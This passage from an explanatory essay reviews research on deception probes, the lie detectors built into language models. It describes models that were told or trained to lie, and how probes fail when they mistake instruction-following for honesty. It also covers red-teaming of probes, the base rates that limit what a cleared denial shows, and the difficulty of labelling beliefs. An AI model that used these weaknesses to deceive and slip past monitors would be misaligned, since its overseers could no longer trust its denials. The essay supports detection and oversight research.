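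von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, examined what such probes respond to. They had models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, and counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says in its normal role. Most of the eight existing probes they tested seemed to do well, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But the false answers always followed an instruction to play a character and the true ones never did, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction.

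The researchers then put both kinds of answer after the same instruction. The Did-You-Lie probe's score fell from 0.90 to 0.33, meaning it usually ranked false answers as more honest than true ones. Another probe's score fell from 0.86 to 0.44, while two others hardly changed.

Another test separated whether an answer was true from whether it followed instructions. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model gave either "(13)", which is true but ignores the instruction, or "[11]", which is false but follows it. Seven of the eight probes scored below 0.4, so they mostly ranked the answer that followed the instruction as the honest one. The eighth scored 0.96 but failed a different test completely. In these probes' training data, honest answers had usually followed instructions too.

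Better training data can fix some of these failures. Von Klinski and colleagues added examples in which the model was told to answer incorrectly, and their new probe scored 0.98 when both answers followed the same instruction. It also passed all three of their tests for misleading cues, although they had designed the training data with those cues in mind. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes trained on more varied writing styles scored about 0.98 on styles absent from their training data. Kumar attributes the earlier failures to narrow training data rather than to a basic flaw in the probes.

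Even so, a probe that passes the known tests can fail under other conditions. On Gemma 4 31B, the Did-You-Lie probe was nearly perfect on all three tests for misleading cues but scored 0.17 when true and false answers followed the same instruction to play a character. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other misleading cues probably remain unidentified.

### Whether an account has to hold everywhere

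Researchers at the laboratories can reply that an account only needs to hold where they use it. For example, Anthropic's steering vector for Sonnet 4.5 only had to work on one set of alignment tests. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) recommend deciding which kinds of deception matter and using a suitable probe for each. A single general probe improved AUROC by only 0.03 over a standard probe, while choosing the best probe for each kind of deception afterwards improved it by 0.11.

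Other sciences also use theories that fail outside a certain range, such as Newton's laws, which break down near the speed of light. Engineers who use these laws can measure speed, so they know when they are approaching the limit. The toy network has a similar limit at y = 10. But nobody knows the corresponding limits for a lie detector, and researchers did not discover that obedience was a problem until someone thought to separate it from truth.

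To find such failures, one group can *red-team* another group's method by deliberately looking for cases that defeat it. The obedience test, for example, exposed a weakness and led to a better probe. Developers can also retrain and retest a probe for each new model, as Cooney and colleagues did, so the same probe doesn't have to work on every model.

How reliable a detector must be depends on what developers want to conclude from it. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a *weak hope*, that lie detectors will be one useful auditing tool among many, from a *strong hope*, that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. Suppose that 10% of a model's denials are lies, and that a probe catches 31% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers. Its balanced accuracy is 0.65, the same as the Did-You-Lie probe's score on trained lies. A flagged denial has a 78% chance of being a lie,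 which justifies an investigation, but a cleared denial still has a 7% chance, only slightly below the original 10%.

This supports the weak hope. ARC's worry is about the denials that pass, and for those the probe provides almost no reassurance.

More capable models could be easier to interpret in some ways. Cooney and colleagues tested their detectors on 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, and every detector did better on more capable models. Perhaps such models represent their own honesty more clearly. But these models had been told to lie. The models trained to lie all had 27 billion parameters, so the study can't show whether lies learned in training also become easier to detect as models improve.

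Labelling also gets harder as models become more capable. Researchers can label an answer to 7 + 6, but not an answer to a question that only the model can answer. They would have to train the probe on easier questions and trust it on harder ones, which is the problem ARC raised in 2021 in its example of the diamond and the camera.

Red-teaming has a related limit. To show that a test model is lying, the red team has to establish that it believes something else, which Cooney and colleagues point out is itself a form of lie detection. They could include their 13 models because the models' written output revealed their beliefs. Such a test would exclude any model whose real beliefs left no sign researchers could recognise, so a detector's score would provide no direct evidence about that model.
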